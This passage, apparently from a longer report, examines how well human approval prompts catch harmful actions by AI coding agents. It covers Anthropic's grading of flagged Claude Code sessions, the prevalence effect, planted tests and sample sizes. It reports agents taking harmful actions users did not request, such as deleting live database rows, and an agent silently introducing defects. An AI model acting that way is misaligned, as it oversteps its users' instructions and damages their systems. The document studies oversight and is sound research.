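Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The model scored the severity of any harm from 0 (fully reversible) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company), and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database would score 7 for severity. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every level of severity.

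These users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, so the gap may come from how they chose. If users follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand, more of the manual sessions will involve live systems, where more can break.

The flagging could also create a gap by itself. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flag all the harmful ones. They flag 1,000 sessions in total under manual approval but 2,625 in auto mode, because they also flag dangerous attempts that auto mode blocked. The harmful share of flagged sessions is then 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. These numbers are invented, but nobody can rule out a similar effect without knowing what share of all sessions were seriously harmful.

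Many users have standing rules that let some commands run without asking, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may never have reached a person. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so part of the difference between the two modes may be due to careless rules rather than people approving actions carelessly.

One bias probably works in the opposite direction, because agents in auto mode can work for longer without stopping, which gives them more chances to do harm in each session. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it compared, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The comparison agrees with the experiment but adds little evidence. A better comparison would assign the mode at random and count the harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

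### Why people miss rare harm

Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 13.6%, far below the 45% that Hossain and colleagues measured with a conventional prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a rate of 60% among people who were asked to approve each action, and they also let 94% of the required actions through. The studies differ in many ways, including how common harmful requests were. Half of the requests were harmful in Hossain and colleagues' study and 7 of 18 were overreach in the permission-policy study, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

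People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in their experiment missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time. Later researchers found the same effect in searches for driving hazards, dangerous items in luggage and signs of disease in medical images.

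For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. The mammograms had invented names and dates, and radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it. The test cases raised the share of mammograms showing cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing a test case. Six of the radiologists later examined all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

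| | In normal work (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in normal work were found by all six laboratory readers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the setting changed along with the prevalence and only some of the readers were the same. But people usually have more reason to be careful with real patients than in an experiment, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the misses in normal work.

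When targets are rare, people mainly demand more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in this criterion (Hedges' *g* of 1.80) but no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

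The shift was also larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Approvers seldom learn this, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for them. Reporting outcomes to approvers, as recommended earlier for actions whose consequences appear slowly, therefore has a drawback. An approver who hears a hundred times that an approved action turned out fine may become more willing to approve the next one.

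A test with too many harmful requests can overstate how well an approver catches them in normal work, and a rough calculation shows by how much. The radiologists' criterion shifted by about 0.44 standard deviations between the laboratory and normal work. If Hossain and colleagues' volunteers shifted by the same amount and their sensitivity stayed at 1.26, their catch rate would fall from 45% to about 29%, and their false-alarm rate from 8% to about 3%. The likelihood ratio of a yes would rise from 0.60 to 0.74, making a yes weaker evidence that a request is harmless. Nobody has measured this shift for approval prompts, and it could be larger, because harmful requests may be much rarer than 1%.

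People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap. Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent these misses. *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals also miss fake IDs when fakes are rare.

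### Tests that change the approver

Planting many tests makes harmful requests seem more common, which can help approvers catch more of the real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials that all contained a T and told participants about it after each answer, participants found the T more often and false alarms stayed rare.

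The improvement applied only to targets like the planted ones. When participants searched for both a T and an O, and the extra trials all contained only one of the letters, they got no better at finding the other. If a company plants only dangerous deletions, its approvers may get better at noticing deletions but remain just as likely to approve an email to the wrong customer. The company should therefore vary the errors it plants and report the catch rate separately for each kind of harm.

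How many tests to plant depends on what the company wants from them. A few tests spread over months, as in the hospital, measure how people normally perform. Frequent tests with feedback, as at airports, may improve performance, but the measured catch rate holds only while the testing continues.

### How many tests a small organization needs

Suppose a software firm has five developers who each answer 40 approval prompts a day. The number of planted tests needed to estimate their catch rate within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is roughly

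*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *m*²

The firm doesn't know *c* yet, so it should assume 50%, which gives the largest sample size. For a margin of 10 percentage points, it needs 96 tests. To keep tests to 1% of all prompts, it can plant two each working day, which takes nearly ten weeks. It can also estimate the rejection rate precisely from the roughly 9,500 ordinary prompts in that time, without extra tests.

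Some questions need fewer tests than this, and others need more.

| Question | Planted tests | Working days at two a day |
|---|---|---|
| Are the approvals better than random? | 10 | 5 |
| Is the catch rate above 90%? | 29, with none missed | 15 |
| What is the catch rate, within 10 points? | 96 | 48 |
| Does it fall from 50% early in a session to 30% late? | About 180, half early and half late | 90 |

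The first row assumes that the developers reject 5% of ordinary requests. Someone rejecting 5% at random would catch three or more of ten planted tests only about 1% of the time, while someone with a true catch rate of 50% would do so about 95% of the time. In the second row, an approver with a true catch rate of 90% would catch all 29 only about 5% of the time. In the last row, the firm has an 80% chance of detecting the decline.

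These numbers describe the five developers together. Each would see only about 19 of the 96 tests, and someone who caught 10 of 19 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 32% to 73%, so the firm shouldn't use individual catch rates to rank or punish people.

The method doesn't work for rare requests. If tests made up 1% of requests, someone who approves one post a week would see a test about once every two years. The company could instead give that person a dozen drafts in one sitting, some of them bad, and treat the result as an upper estimate of how they would do in normal work.

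### Signs of failure without a test

Response times are the easiest evidence to collect. At 240 words a minute, a 40-word prompt takes ten seconds to read, so an approver who answers most such prompts within two seconds can't be reading them in full. They may recognize some requests at a glance, so it helps to look at unusual ones separately. An approver who takes as long over an unfamiliar 200-word request as over a routine one probably isn't reading either request.

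A reviewer getting faster doesn't by itself mean that approval is failing. The mammography specialists sped up from 73.7 seconds per woman at the start of a session to 55.1 seconds by the 200th, without finding fewer cancers. Long response times don't prove that approval works either, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took their time and still missed many harmful requests.

Approvers sometimes admit that they don't read prompts carefully. Only 3 of the 16 people whom Li and colleagues questioned said they did, and one practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that they often approve without much thought when rushing to finish something. Such admissions are worth taking seriously, but an approver's confidence is not good evidence of a careful review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects with no visible symptoms.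 Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

Past incidents are another source of evidence. When an agent does something harmful, the company can look up whether a person approved the action, what the approval prompt showed and how many seconds the person took.
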